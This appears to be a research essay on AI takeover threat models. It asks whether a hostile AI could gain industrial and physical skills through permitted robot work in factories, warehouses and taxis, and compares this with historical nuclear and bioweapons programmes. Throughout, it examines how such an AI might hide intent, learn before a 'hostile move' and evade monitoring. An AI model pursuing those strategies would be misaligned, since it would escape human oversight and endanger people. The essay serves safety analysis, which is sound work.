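Most scientists do not yet use AI for hands-on laboratory work. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers, mostly at their workplaces. The researchers had 2 to 28 years of experience and did hands-on work in fields such as nuclear fusion, neuroscience, biochemistry and field robotics. They gave three main reasons for not using AI in physical tasks: a mistake could ruin months of work or hurt someone, the tools were hard to reach in places such as clean rooms, and AI lacked an expert's tacit knowledge and physical skill.

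The examples Hou and colleagues give resemble Collins's. People who make fuel capsules for fusion experiments judge partly by how a capsule feels through their tools. Hou and colleagues note that even video would not capture this. A roboticist working at a remote volcano had to improvise with the materials available to get an experiment running.

Interviews like these can show what scientists believe, how they use AI now and what they would hand over to it, but not what AI is able to learn. Hou and colleagues let participants decide what "AI" meant, and most talked about chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they were not comparing themselves with a robot that had practised at a bench. Some of the reluctance was also a matter of preference, since one participant wanted to "do the actual work" herself. Twelve people, recruited by email and word of mouth, are too few to estimate how common these views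 are.

Still, these beliefs affect how much practice AI gets. If scientists keep AI away from their most delicate and expensive experiments, it will learn to pour and heat through permitted work long before it learns to handle a fusion capsule, and the delay argument will remain stronger for the hardest skills.

The same people were much happier to let AI watch. When Hou and colleagues asked them to sketch an ideal assistant, they proposed systems that would monitor experiments, do chores and organise the knowledge of a whole laboratory. The last kind would collect the small facts that colleagues usually pass on in conversation, such as which instrument drifts in hot weather and whose notes to trust. An AI could learn these facts from staff without touching the equipment.

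## What deployed robots are learning in factories and on roads

Manufacturers have been more willing than scientists to give physical work to machines. Most of that work is still narrow, and the humanoid robots that get the most attention have done much less of it than warehouse arms and driverless taxis.

### Humanoids in car plants and clothing factories

Figure, the company whose robots tidied the 30 homes, ran its earlier Figure 02 model at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for eleven months. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and set them on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that the pilot used two robots.

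The BMW total is fewer hours than one full-time worker does in a year. The 96 robots in the Chinese fleet experiment collected 660 hours of practice in one day, so at that rate they would have passed the BMW total on the second day.

Figure set targets for the robots to load all three parts of a set correctly more than 99 per cent of the time and to need no human interventions during a shift, but it published no results for either. BMW's line also required a complete cycle every 84 seconds. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours averages one cycle every 150 seconds, although the robots may have spent much of that time waiting for the line.

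The robots seem to have learned the job mostly before they arrived at the plant. BMW Group reported that movements trained in the laboratory carried over to stable shift work faster than it had expected. The lessons Figure describes from the plant are largely about engineering. The forearm broke more often than any other part, so the company redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot, Figure 03. Figure's engineers know that lesson and the new design reflects it, but a robot policy would not contain it.

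Figure 03 has a harder job. BMW announced on 25 June 2026 (the date given in eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*) that the new robot would start sequencing parts at Spartanburg. Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that components arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to put them on a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them.

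BMW is also trying Hexagon's wheeled humanoid, AEON, at its plant in Leipzig. According to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026), a first test took place in December 2025, and a pilot phase in battery assembly and component manufacturing began in June 2026. Hexagon's robotics president, Arnaud Robert, told Koetsier in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (2026) that one task is to pick up a car's spoiler and carry it about a hundred feet to another line.

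Hexagon (2026) announced that Schaeffler, a maker of bearings and motion systems, intends to deploy at least 1,000 AEON robots across its plants worldwide by 2032. In a 2025 pilot, AEON loaded, unloaded and inspected parts at a station with several machines. Schaeffler has since opened a "Humanoid Gym" in Germany, where the robot learns new tasks by imitation and repetition on typical jobs from Schaeffler's factories, without disrupting production, according to Hexagon's *Towards factory deployment* (2026).

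China is building similar centres. One that opened in Cixi in May 2026 has 40 robots and mock-ups of work from nine local industries, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Its operators expect more than 90 hours of useful training a day once it is fully running, or a little over two hours per robot.

Chinese clothing manufacturers are testing robots from Aitu, a company whose machines separate pieces of fabric, lay them flat and line them up for sewing. Aitu reports a 97 per cent success rate at separating pieces. At that rate, a robot separating three pieces a minute would fail about five times an hour. The figure covers only one category of product and one type of fabric. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that the robots cannot yet run a whole production flow without people.

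A robot called the G2 did better on more rigid objects, completing 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. If that shift was typical, the true error rate is probably below about 0.13 per cent, but the robot's maker chose which trial to publicise.

It makes little difference to the early-learning argument whether robots practise on a production line or in a training gym next door, because both are permitted and both come before any hostile move. A gym can also offer rare and awkward jobs that a factory would never give to a robot that is still learning. But somebody has to think of those jobs and pay for them, and so far the companies are paying for practice at the same loading and sorting they want done on the line.

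### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon uses more than a million robots, but only a few thousand of them are arms that pick things up, according to 虎嗅's *亚马逊披露仓库机器人规模* (2026). Most of the rest move shelves and carts. A Hercules unit, for example, lifts a set of shelves and brings it to a worker, as BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines* reported.

The arms with the most experience are Amazon's Robin arms, which take packages from a pile one at a time. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fleet handles up to 6 million packages a day and has handled over 2 billion in total. On a busy day, the fleet handles more than sixty times as many objects as Figure's robots did in the whole BMW pilot. Amazon used the production records to train a model that predicts which grasps will succeed.

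Closed packages are fairly easy to grip. Amazon's newer Vulcan robots handle loose goods of many shapes, stored behind elastic bands in fabric shelves, so they have to push items aside by touch. A trial in Spokane, Washington, grew from six of these robots to 30, according to *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, 2025).

*Stow* (2025) reports unusually full results for the half of the job that involves putting items in. Across 100,000 attempts, the robot succeeded 85.9 per cent of the time. In another 9.3 per cent, it kept hold of the item and could try again later. The remaining 4.8 per cent ended in a defect, usually an item falling on the floor. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floors.

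The robot also learned from its own work. Before each attempt, software compares the possible combinations of item, bin and method, and picks the one with the best expected hourly rate:

expected rate = p × (N + 1) ÷ (T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N ÷ (T + t₀)

N is the number of items already stowed, T is the time spent so far, and p is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The attempt takes time t₁ if it succeeds and t₀ if it fails. The researchers trained a model on past attempts to estimate p, t₁ and t₀, which raised the stowing rate by 7 per cent.

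Suppose the robot has stowed 224 items in the past hour. Given the average results in *Stow*, its expected rate is 224.2 an hour if it puts the next item into free space, and 223.7 if it sweeps other items aside first, because sweeps take longer and succeed only two-thirds of the time. The software will therefore choose the easy job whenever there is one. To get data on hard jobs, the researchers had the robot choose a method at random or accept a tighter fit on up to 5 per cent of attempts. They also had to keep collecting new data, because the old records became less useful whenever they changed how the robot moved.

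Taking items out is harder to automate. From January to March 2025, Amazon's software screened requests for suitability and sent Vulcan 6,561 that passed. The robot attempted 5,157 and completed 4,690, which is 90.9 per cent of attempts but only 71.5 per cent of requests. For about a fifth of requests, it could not deal with the elastic band or find a safe way to reach the item, so the system sent the shelves to a person. These figures are nearly two years old, and Amazon plans to roll Vulcan out more widely in 2027.

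Amazon's researchers want to improve the screening so that fewer unsuitable items reach the robot, because every failure means another trip for the shelves. This makes sense for a warehouse, but it gives the robots more and more practice at what they can nearly do already and leaves the difficult cases to people. A business has a reason to pay for the occasional risky attempt, as the stowing team did, only if it expects the robot to take over that work soon.

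### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's driverless taxis have the longest record of unsupervised work among ordinary people. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) describes the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June. An American driving 13,000 miles a year would need about 20,000 years to cover that distance. Waymo found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

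On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Several had driven into an area closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

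The failure resembles Collins's example of cycling through traffic, which takes collective knowledge as well as balance. Police who drive a patrol car slowly across several lanes are sending a message to other drivers, most of whom understand it the first time they see it. Waymo's cars had far more practice than any human at steering, braking and keeping their distance, but that practice did not teach them what the patrol car's movement meant.

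This particular gap might not hinder a hostile system, which would not need to satisfy the highway patrol. The general pattern is more of a problem for the early-learning argument, because a machine can be safer than people across hundreds of millions of ordinary miles and still make foolish mistakes when a road is laid out unusually. After a takeover, roads with abandoned vehicles, dead traffic lights and no repair crews would be normal. Waymo also maps each new city before it starts service there, so even its driving on ordinary roads depends on mapping that somebody would have to keep up.

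### The skills an industrial base needs

US input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, which makes it possible to work backwards from chips and robots to all the industries that Cotra's self-sufficient AI would need, from mining to machine tools. This excludes most waiters and doctors and leaves mainly heavy industry. O*NET, a US database of occupations, divides the remaining jobs into activities. The rough shares below weight each activity by the number of people who do it.

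| Kind of work | Share of labour | Practice that machines get today |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, records and coordination, or work the economy could drop | just over half | Language models do similar office work |
| Driving vehicles and operating machines | 6% | Taxis, mine trucks, some excavators and cranes |
| Inspecting and measuring | 8% | Patrol robots and factory cameras |
| Hands-on work in factories | about 16% | Much loading, sorting and carrying, but less assembly |
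| Hands-on work outdoors | about 11% | Some digging and pile-driving |
| Hands-on installation, maintenance and repair | about 6% | Almost none |

About a third of the work therefore needs movement and dexterity, and half of that is in factories, where today's robots get most of their practice. Even there, they mainly move objects from one known place to another. The G2 also cuts screw threads in seat-belt parts, in as little as 12.9 seconds compared with 18 for a worker, but in most of the other jobs the robot only puts the part in position for a conventional machine.

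In September 2026, the robot maker UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, China, to produce humanoid robots. It may be the closest match to what a self-sufficient AI would need. According to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026), UBTECH's own wheeled robots unload pallets, pick parts and restock the workstations, and automatic stations drive more than 2,000 screws. The evidence for the planned pace of one robot every ten minutes is so far limited to a simulation and a very short period of operation.

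Repair is a small part of the total and among the hardest to automate, because breakdowns are irregular and the mechanic may have to find a hidden connector by feel. Robots get no practice at repair from the jobs at Spartanburg, in the garment factories or on Amazon's shelves. Those jobs create more repair work for people, who have to deal with failures such as a humanoid's broken forearm. Samsung's team for maintaining chip-making equipment is aiming at repair skills, but it has only just started.

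Engineers can make equipment easier for robots to repair by building it from replaceable modules. In aircraft and data centres, technicians often replace a whole faulty module with a spare and repair the old one on a bench. A robot that can load sheet metal to within five millimetres is much closer to swapping a module than to fixing one in place. If companies rebuild their plants around such modules, years of ordinary loading would become useful practice for maintenance. But most existing power stations and chip factories do not work that way, and companies would also need a supply of spares.

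A robot with no repair practice might still be close to learning it. People need at most a few thousand hours to master even the hardest machines, and an AI that learned as fast as a person could split those hours among many robots. It would need broken equipment to practise on, which it could get during legitimate deployment from thousands of customers whose machines break down all the time. If it waited until after a hostile move, it would have to learn on the machines that kept it running.

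### Who ends up with the experience

Amazon and Waymo each keep the whole process in-house. Amazon owns the warehouse, runs the robot, stores the records and trains the models, so it needs no customer's permission to reuse what a robot has learned. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms. Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay by the following February but kept the underlying technology for other projects.

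Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google, which develops the Gemini models. Common ownership makes it easier to combine Waymo's driving records with a general model, but it is not evidence that anyone has done so.

At BMW, Figure has the robots' logs, including a record of every intervention, and says they shaped its later work. BMW has the plant's data. It has merged the separate data stores of its production system into a single platform, which it presents to technology companies as a reason to test their robots in its factories. Figure 03 is being developed in parallel at the plant and at Figure, according to Torka, so information must be moving in both directions. When they announced the work, neither company specified who owns the recordings or whether Figure may use them to train robots for BMW's competitors.

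Hexagon and Schaeffler were more open about their purpose, calling the generation and use of production data a key focus of their partnership because it should let AEON start new jobs in new places sooner. Hexagon's robots also work for BMW. A robot in a bearing factory could benefit from what another robot learned about batteries if Hexagon trains one model on both customers' records, but not if the contracts keep those records apart. Koetsier lists customer-specific factory data among the things that matter to Hexagon, which would fit either arrangement.

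Robot makers can themselves rely on suppliers. Huang's *Hexagon Taps NVIDIA Robotics and AI Software to Build and Deploy AEON* describes how Hexagon built its AEON robot with software from the chip company NVIDIA. Many robot makers can use the same supplier's tools without sending anything back, much as a company can write letters in Word without Microsoft learning about its business. The supplier gets the robots' experience only if somebody agrees to share records or trained weights.

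The wording of a contract could therefore decide whether the experience of a thousand robots trains one model or is divided among many models that don't share what they learn. Robot makers want to pool everything, but a manufacturer that has spent decades learning how to make bearings has good reason not to let that knowledge be used to train its rivals' robots.

### Narrow policies and general models

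People who worry about a hostile AI usually have in mind a general model that can plan, write software and persuade. The physical experience described here has mostly gone into other models. The one that improved Amazon's stowing is a set of decision trees that takes measurements, such as the gap between an item's height and the bin's, and returns a probability. Stealing it would help a general model slightly with stowing items and not at all with turbines.

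This objection describes the present situation well, but nothing forces developers to keep the systems separate, and several trends are bringing them together.

Developers increasingly start from a shared base model. Physical Intelligence trained one general model and adapted it to making espresso and handling laundry and boxes. Amazon now uses foundation models (large models trained on broad data) on the Sparrow arms that handle individual goods. BMW has the same ambition for its humanoids, judging by the quotation in the title of the Autohaus article *Einmal beibringen, überall können* (roughly, "teach once, able everywhere"). Each new policy starts with the base model's skills, but what it learns on the job reaches the base model only if the developer retrains that model on the new records.

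That makes the records more important than the policies. Records of two billion package picks can train models that nobody had thought of when the arms made the picks, including much more general ones. The stowing researchers' trouble with outdated data shows a limit, because a record of how one gripper failed is less informative about a different gripper. Even so, pictures of what happened when a robot pushed a soft bag against a hard box should remain useful for predicting how bags and boxes behave.

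A general model may not need a physical skill in its own weights if it can direct machines that have it, just as a shipping manager can direct lorry drivers without knowing how to drive a lorry. In June 2026 Amazon introduced a mobile warehouse robot that responds to conversational instructions (Reuters, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026). A language model can write such instructions as easily as a person can. BMW defines "physical AI" as robots combined with digital agents that make decisions on their own. It linked Figure 02 to its existing robot systems through standard interfaces, which should make it easier for one agent to direct machines from several makers.

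This last route undermines the objection most, because it needs no merging of data and companies want it for ordinary reasons. But the hostile system would depend on access to the robots. A factory's owner can cut the connection, and a stolen copy of the planner on a distant server would have no robots to direct. The planner also can't make a robot use a skill that no robot has. A fleet that can drive, carry, sort and load might still be unable to replace a bearing.

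### Recording skilled workers and directing them

Mechanics and technicians already have the skills that robots are not practising, so companies might get the experience from them instead. Figure's Index, a collection of recordings of human activity that improved its robots' housework, was growing each day by 40 times the total running time of the BMW pilot. How much such recordings help with an industrial base depends on whom companies record. A model would learn little about aligning a pump from ten thousand hours of people folding towels, but footage from a maintenance crew's helmet cameras would show it the faults, the tools, the wrong guesses and the fix.

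Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that something like this will become normal before robots replace human labourers. It divides the growth of an automated economy into three stages. AI systems first direct human labourers, then robots replace the labourers, and eventually very small machines replace the robots. The first stage should come soonest because it needs smarter AI but no new hardware. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and the AI would watch them work, advise each of them in real time and reorganise the factory based on what it saw.

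Forethought guesses that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double output again. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 9 to 12. The estimate assumes that good direction can make an average worker nearly as productive as the best, and an average firm nearly as productive as a top one, although part of those gaps must come from better equipment and manual skill. In the Active Site trial, beginners with language models were hardly more successful in the laboratory than beginners without them. A fairer test of Forethought's idea would use experienced workers and an AI that could see what they were doing, and the models have improved since the trial.

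Even a much smaller gain would give companies a reason to try it, and the side effects on know-how could be large. The AI giving the advice would probably be a general model, so it would not have to get the experience from another company's narrow policy. It would also see the whole job, including repairs, improvised fixes and the conversations in which colleagues pass on relational knowledge, and it would see when its advice was wrong. Amazon's Project Eluna, an AI agent that helps warehouse managers make decisions, is a modest beginning, though it does not guide anyone's physical work.

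A camera does not capture how a part feels, so recordings have the same gap that Hou and colleagues pointed out with the fusion capsules. An AI that directs people can ask the mechanic whether the bolt is binding, as long as the mechanic cooperates. It would then know when to worry about a bolt but still be unable to turn one. After a hostile move, it would need either robots that had learned the feel for themselves or people willing to keep doing the physical work for it.

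Workers may also decide not to share their know-how. A technician who suspects that camera footage will be used to train a replacement can hold back crucial details, as the Canadian laser builders did in their published articles. The scarce specialists in Lee's chip factory have more to lose from being recorded than warehouse pickers do, and more power to refuse.

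## Historical cases of civilian skill turned to weapons work

No robot is known to have used skills learned in a permitted job for a hostile project, but people have. The best-documented cases come from nuclear and biological weapons programmes, whose staff often trained in universities and civilian laboratories. These cases provide evidence on whether such skills transfer to weapons work and whether anyone intervenes while people are acquiring them.

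### Copying the first atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections to argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. In their view, if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them back would have to partly reinvent them.

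Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence is how long it took to copy the first atomic bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, says Soviet physicists needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original.

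The Soviet figure overstates the effect of missing know-how, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. Livermore, a second American laboratory, is a cleaner comparison. It opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its first two tests failed. Even there, some of the trouble came from the staff wanting to build something completely different from the Los Alamos designs.

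The original Manhattan Project gives more support to the early-learning argument, since nobody in it had built an atomic bomb before and all their initial skills came from other work. Dennis points to amateur radio, a hobby of almost every technically minded man in America between the wars. It taught future physicists to solder, trace faults and read circuit diagrams, and nobody at the time could have recognised this as preparation for building a weapon. The project's head, General Leslie Groves, had managed the construction of the Pentagon.

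But people with these skills still had a lot to learn. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and not a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

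### Organisation and secrecy

Biological weapons programmes have struggled even with trained staff and plenty of money. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) describes them as slow, expensive and rarely able to achieve what their sponsors expected. She attributes much of this to expertise and organisation, so hiring people with the right degrees was not enough.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* that covert programmes suffer most, because secrecy keeps staff from freely asking colleagues for help and so restricts how knowledge spreads among them.

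This supports the early-learning argument, because a robot in a permitted job learns in the open. Secrecy could slow an AI's learning only once the system had something to hide. Copies on monitored networks might then be unable to share lessons without being detected. If so, anything they still had to learn would take longer than it would have in a factory.

### Khan in the Netherlands

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium, joined the Dutch engineering laboratory FDO in May 1972. FDO was a subcontractor for Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriched uranium. Within a week he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, according to a 2005 Carnegie Endowment chronology. The security check was very light. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reported that he filled in a questionnaire and claimed he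 would soon become a Dutch citizen.

Khan left the Netherlands in December 1975 and went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment work. Pakistan had started its weapons programme in January 1972, four months before he took the Dutch job, so the state intended to build weapons before he learned anything from that job.

Khan brought centrifuge plans back to Pakistan, but they may have slowed its work. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, says that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, described a design that Urenco had abandoned, and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to pursue them. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, that the resulting design took six years, compared with an average of two for simpler machines that countries developed on their own. Montgomery concludes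 that Khan's help slowed Pakistan down, and later slowed Iran and Libya, which bought from him.

The comparison is a little unfair to Khan, because Pakistan lacked much of the industry that other countries had and might have needed more than two years even for the simpler machine. In 1964 the American contractor Union Carbide estimated that some knowledge of US work would cut the time to build a centrifuge plant from eight years to five for one group of countries, and from about nine to seven for another, according to the National Security Archive. By that forecast, most of the delay would have remained.

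Khan's case is better evidence about stolen documents than about practised skill. He had spent three and a half years in one laboratory of a large industry, and the rest of the know-how stayed with Urenco's staff in Europe.

Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in an interview that the authorities held off acting against Khan in 1975 and again in 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about what he was doing (Expatica, 2005). Frits Veerman, a colleague of Khan's, also warned the Dutch security service. According to the Dutch Socialist Party's article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), the service already knew, and the authorities later jailed Veerman and questioned him for three days.

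Lubbers was speaking thirty years after the first of these events, and the official response at the time looks slower than his account suggests. In June 1979, three and a half years after Khan left, a British minister told Parliament that the Dutch government was still making "a full investigation" (Hansard, 1979).

If Lubbers is right, people saw the learning and chose to watch instead of stopping it, which is enough to support the early-learning argument. An AI developer that saw an ambiguous warning sign in a profitable robot would also have reasons to wait for more information.

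### India and the scientists who trained abroad

India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, followed long civilian cooperation with other countries. Canada had supplied a research reactor, which started up in 1960, 14 years before the explosion. Dennis thinks India applied some knowledge from its civilian programme to the weapon, and lists Israel as the only other country to have done so. India also used its energy programme to justify building plants that later produced material for weapons.

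Historians disagree about when India's nuclear researchers first intended to build a bomb. Steven Flank, a scholar of proliferation, claimed that they first tried to find a role in agriculture and turned to the military when that failed. Others, including George Perkovich, hold that they wanted a bomb from the beginning. If Flank is right, the researchers acquired their skills before they intended to use them for weapons.

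American intelligence generally judged India's progress correctly or overestimated it. But governments tightened the rules mainly after the explosion. The United States led efforts to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 and passed a stricter export law in 1978, according to NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation*.

Governments paid much less attention to the movement of students. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) found that countries with successful weapons programmes almost always relied on their own scientists and had often sent the first generation to train in foreign laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, mostly in peaceful technologies, and at least one later led South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Carrigan sees the same pattern in Britain, France, China, Pakistan, India, Iraq and Iran.

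After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid Russian weapons scientists to stay in Russia because it feared they would sell their skills abroad. Carrigan says the feared exodus to hostile states never happened. Meanwhile, hardly anyone monitored who was coming to Russia to learn, and by 2003 the Russians had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers in useful civilian skills at reactor sites. This is the best historical support for the idea that outsiders overlook what people learn through permitted work.

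### Fuhrmann's statistics and Miller's reply

Carrigan started with countries that had made progress towards a bomb and looked back at their training. A study of whether civilian help makes a bomb more likely also has to include countries that received help and never tried to build one.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann found that even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk. However, a government already thinking about a bomb has an extra reason to sign such agreements, so in some cases the intent may have come before the help.

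*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) is the main challenge. It compares countries by whether they had a power reactor running or under construction, using data from 1954 to 2000 for the start of weapons programmes and slightly different periods for the other comparisons.

| Outcome | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
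| Countries seeking weapons that obtained them | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of seeking weapons in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row is weaker support for Fuhrmann than it looks, because it rests on very few events. The percentages correspond to about four new weapons programmes in countries with an energy programme and eleven in the rest. After Miller controlled for national income and industrial capacity, an energy programme multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 1.4, which he could not distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about 7.2. In seven of his nine statistical models, energy programmes were associated with slightly lower odds of starting a weapons programme.

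Miller did not test whether know-how in general helps, because he thought that was close to a tautology: anyone building a nuclear weapon needs some nuclear knowledge. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor, so the two studies measure different things. Training scientists could raise the risk of proliferation even if building power stations does not.

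He also accepts that an energy programme makes a weapon technically easier. He thinks political obstacles cancel this advantage, because a civilian programme attracts spies and inspectors and depends on foreign suppliers who can cut it off. Sweden, for example, set up its energy programme in the late 1940s partly as a foundation for weapons. The programme came to rely on American technology, which gave the United States a way to discourage Sweden from using it for a bomb.

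Miller's results do little to weaken the premise that skill transfers, but they are stronger evidence against the premise that nobody interferes with the learning. The extra attention did not make American analysts much more accurate. Subtracting the errors in the table leaves 37 per cent of assessments correct for countries with energy programmes and 33 per cent for the others. The main difference was that analysts made more overestimates and fewer underestimates, which is safer if the aim is to catch weapons programmes early.

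People had worried that civilian nuclear work could lead to weapons since 1946, when an American report warned that civilian and military nuclear technology were largely the same. Governments responded with inspections and export rules, and Miller calls the original fear a partly "self-defeating prophecy". Ordinary factory robots face no comparable inspections to check what else their skills could be used for.

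### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with educated members, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government, but the programme failed. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and based on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The members' education was enough for the cult to carry out deadly chemical attacks, but not for its biological programme to succeed.

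It is unclear how much of Aum's failure came from missing skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the problems of organisation and secrecy that hampered large state programmes also hampered Aum. The cult's scientists worked in hiding, without outside colleagues who might have corrected them. Many beginners in the Active Site trial managed cell culture without a teacher, but they had a proper laboratory and permission to use it.

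Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that the cult carried on despite repeated failures, which gave the authorities more opportunities to discover what it was doing. An AI system that had practised in permitted work would have made many of its mistakes years earlier, in places where people expect a learner to make them.

Aum is only one group, and a very strange one. Its failure shows that a scientific education can be too general to help much with a particular hands-on project. It is weaker evidence about someone who has spent years practising the same operations in a legitimate job.

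### How far the comparison with AI holds

All these programmes depended on people, who are slow to train and cannot be copied. Dennis reports that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea of uninventing the bomb relies on such people retiring or dying without passing on what they know.

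An AI's skills are stored in its weights, so they aren't lost when workers retire, and a thief who copied the weights of an experienced maintenance model would get the kind of skill that Khan had to leave behind. An AI would therefore probably face shorter delays than human programmes did for lack of tacit knowledge, at least where it has already learned the relevant job.

Copying the skill would not reproduce the industry that supports it. Montgomery uses the term "absorption capacity" for the money, equipment and organisational maturity a country needs to use imported technology. Pakistan had too little absorption capacity, and Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure and trained staff. An AI cut off from its usual suppliers could also be short of it.

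Ordinary industry can also improve until special experience matters less. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering caught up with what the machines required. The remaining difficulty was running a research programme, and Libya seems to have failed at that, as possibly did Iraq. Widespread robots could lower barriers in the same way by making now-rare skills available in any industrial town, even if no robot had ever practised for a hostile project.

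States also had far more time than a hostile AI is likely to get. Pakistan could spend six years on a centrifuge design, and keep going after foreign governments knew about Khan, because no outsider could switch the programme off. An AI may depend on data centres and power stations controlled by people who, if they were willing to act, might be able to stop it within a few weeks. A delay that made no difference to whether Pakistan got the bomb could therefore cause an AI to fail, and early practice that removed the delay could let it succeed. Slow steps that practice cannot shorten, such as building a plutonium industry, would also matter more for an AI.

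The historical record also leaves out any programme that nobody has discovered. Miller's comparison of intelligence assessments includes only those the United States has declassified. Iraq's nuclear programme was nearly a much worse surprise. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. A 1983 CIA report found no identifiable weapons programme, partly because analysts expected Iraq to take the civilian reactor route. Iraq was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1990–91 Gulf War, fought mainly for other reasons, led to the end of the programme.

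Historians who trace the careers of a bomb's builders will nearly always find a civilian laboratory, but this does not tell them how often people trained in such laboratories go on to build bombs. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons, and most of their engineers spent their careers generating electricity.

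## What outsiders could see while the learning goes on

A visitor to one of those 28 countries could have counted the reactors and, with more effort, found out how good the engineers were, but that would not have revealed whether the government would one day want a bomb. Similarly, people watching AI learn physical work can count the machines, and can measure the skill if somebody tests it, but this may not reveal an intention to cause harm.

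Under the early-learning argument, people would still have time to respond, but it would come before the hostile move instead of after it. Learning in permitted work happens in front of customers, suppliers and journalists, and it may take years. How useful that time is depends on what people can see and what they are willing to do about it.

### Counting the machines

Towards the end of their conversation, Cotra and Lee named the things they would watch over the next two or three years.

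| Indicator | Proposed by | Some recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of each step in making chips and power | Cotra | Samsung has a team for robot maintenance in fabs, and GlobalFoundries plans to test a humanoid in early 2027 |
| Number of people AI systems still need | Cotra | Cotra's own guess is tens of millions |
| Quality of robot hands | Cotra | Figure has built touch sensors into robot fingertips |
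| Number of humanoid robots | Both | Companies make thousands or tens of thousands, by Cotra's account |
| Cost and ease of repair of humanoids | Lee | At BMW, the forearm of Figure's robot broke more often than any other part |

The number of people AI still needs is the most direct indicator of self-sufficiency and probably the hardest to measure. Cotra wants someone to go through the whole supply chain, from power stations to TSMC's fabs, and record what people and robots do at each step. She would then track how many people could suddenly die without affecting the AI systems.

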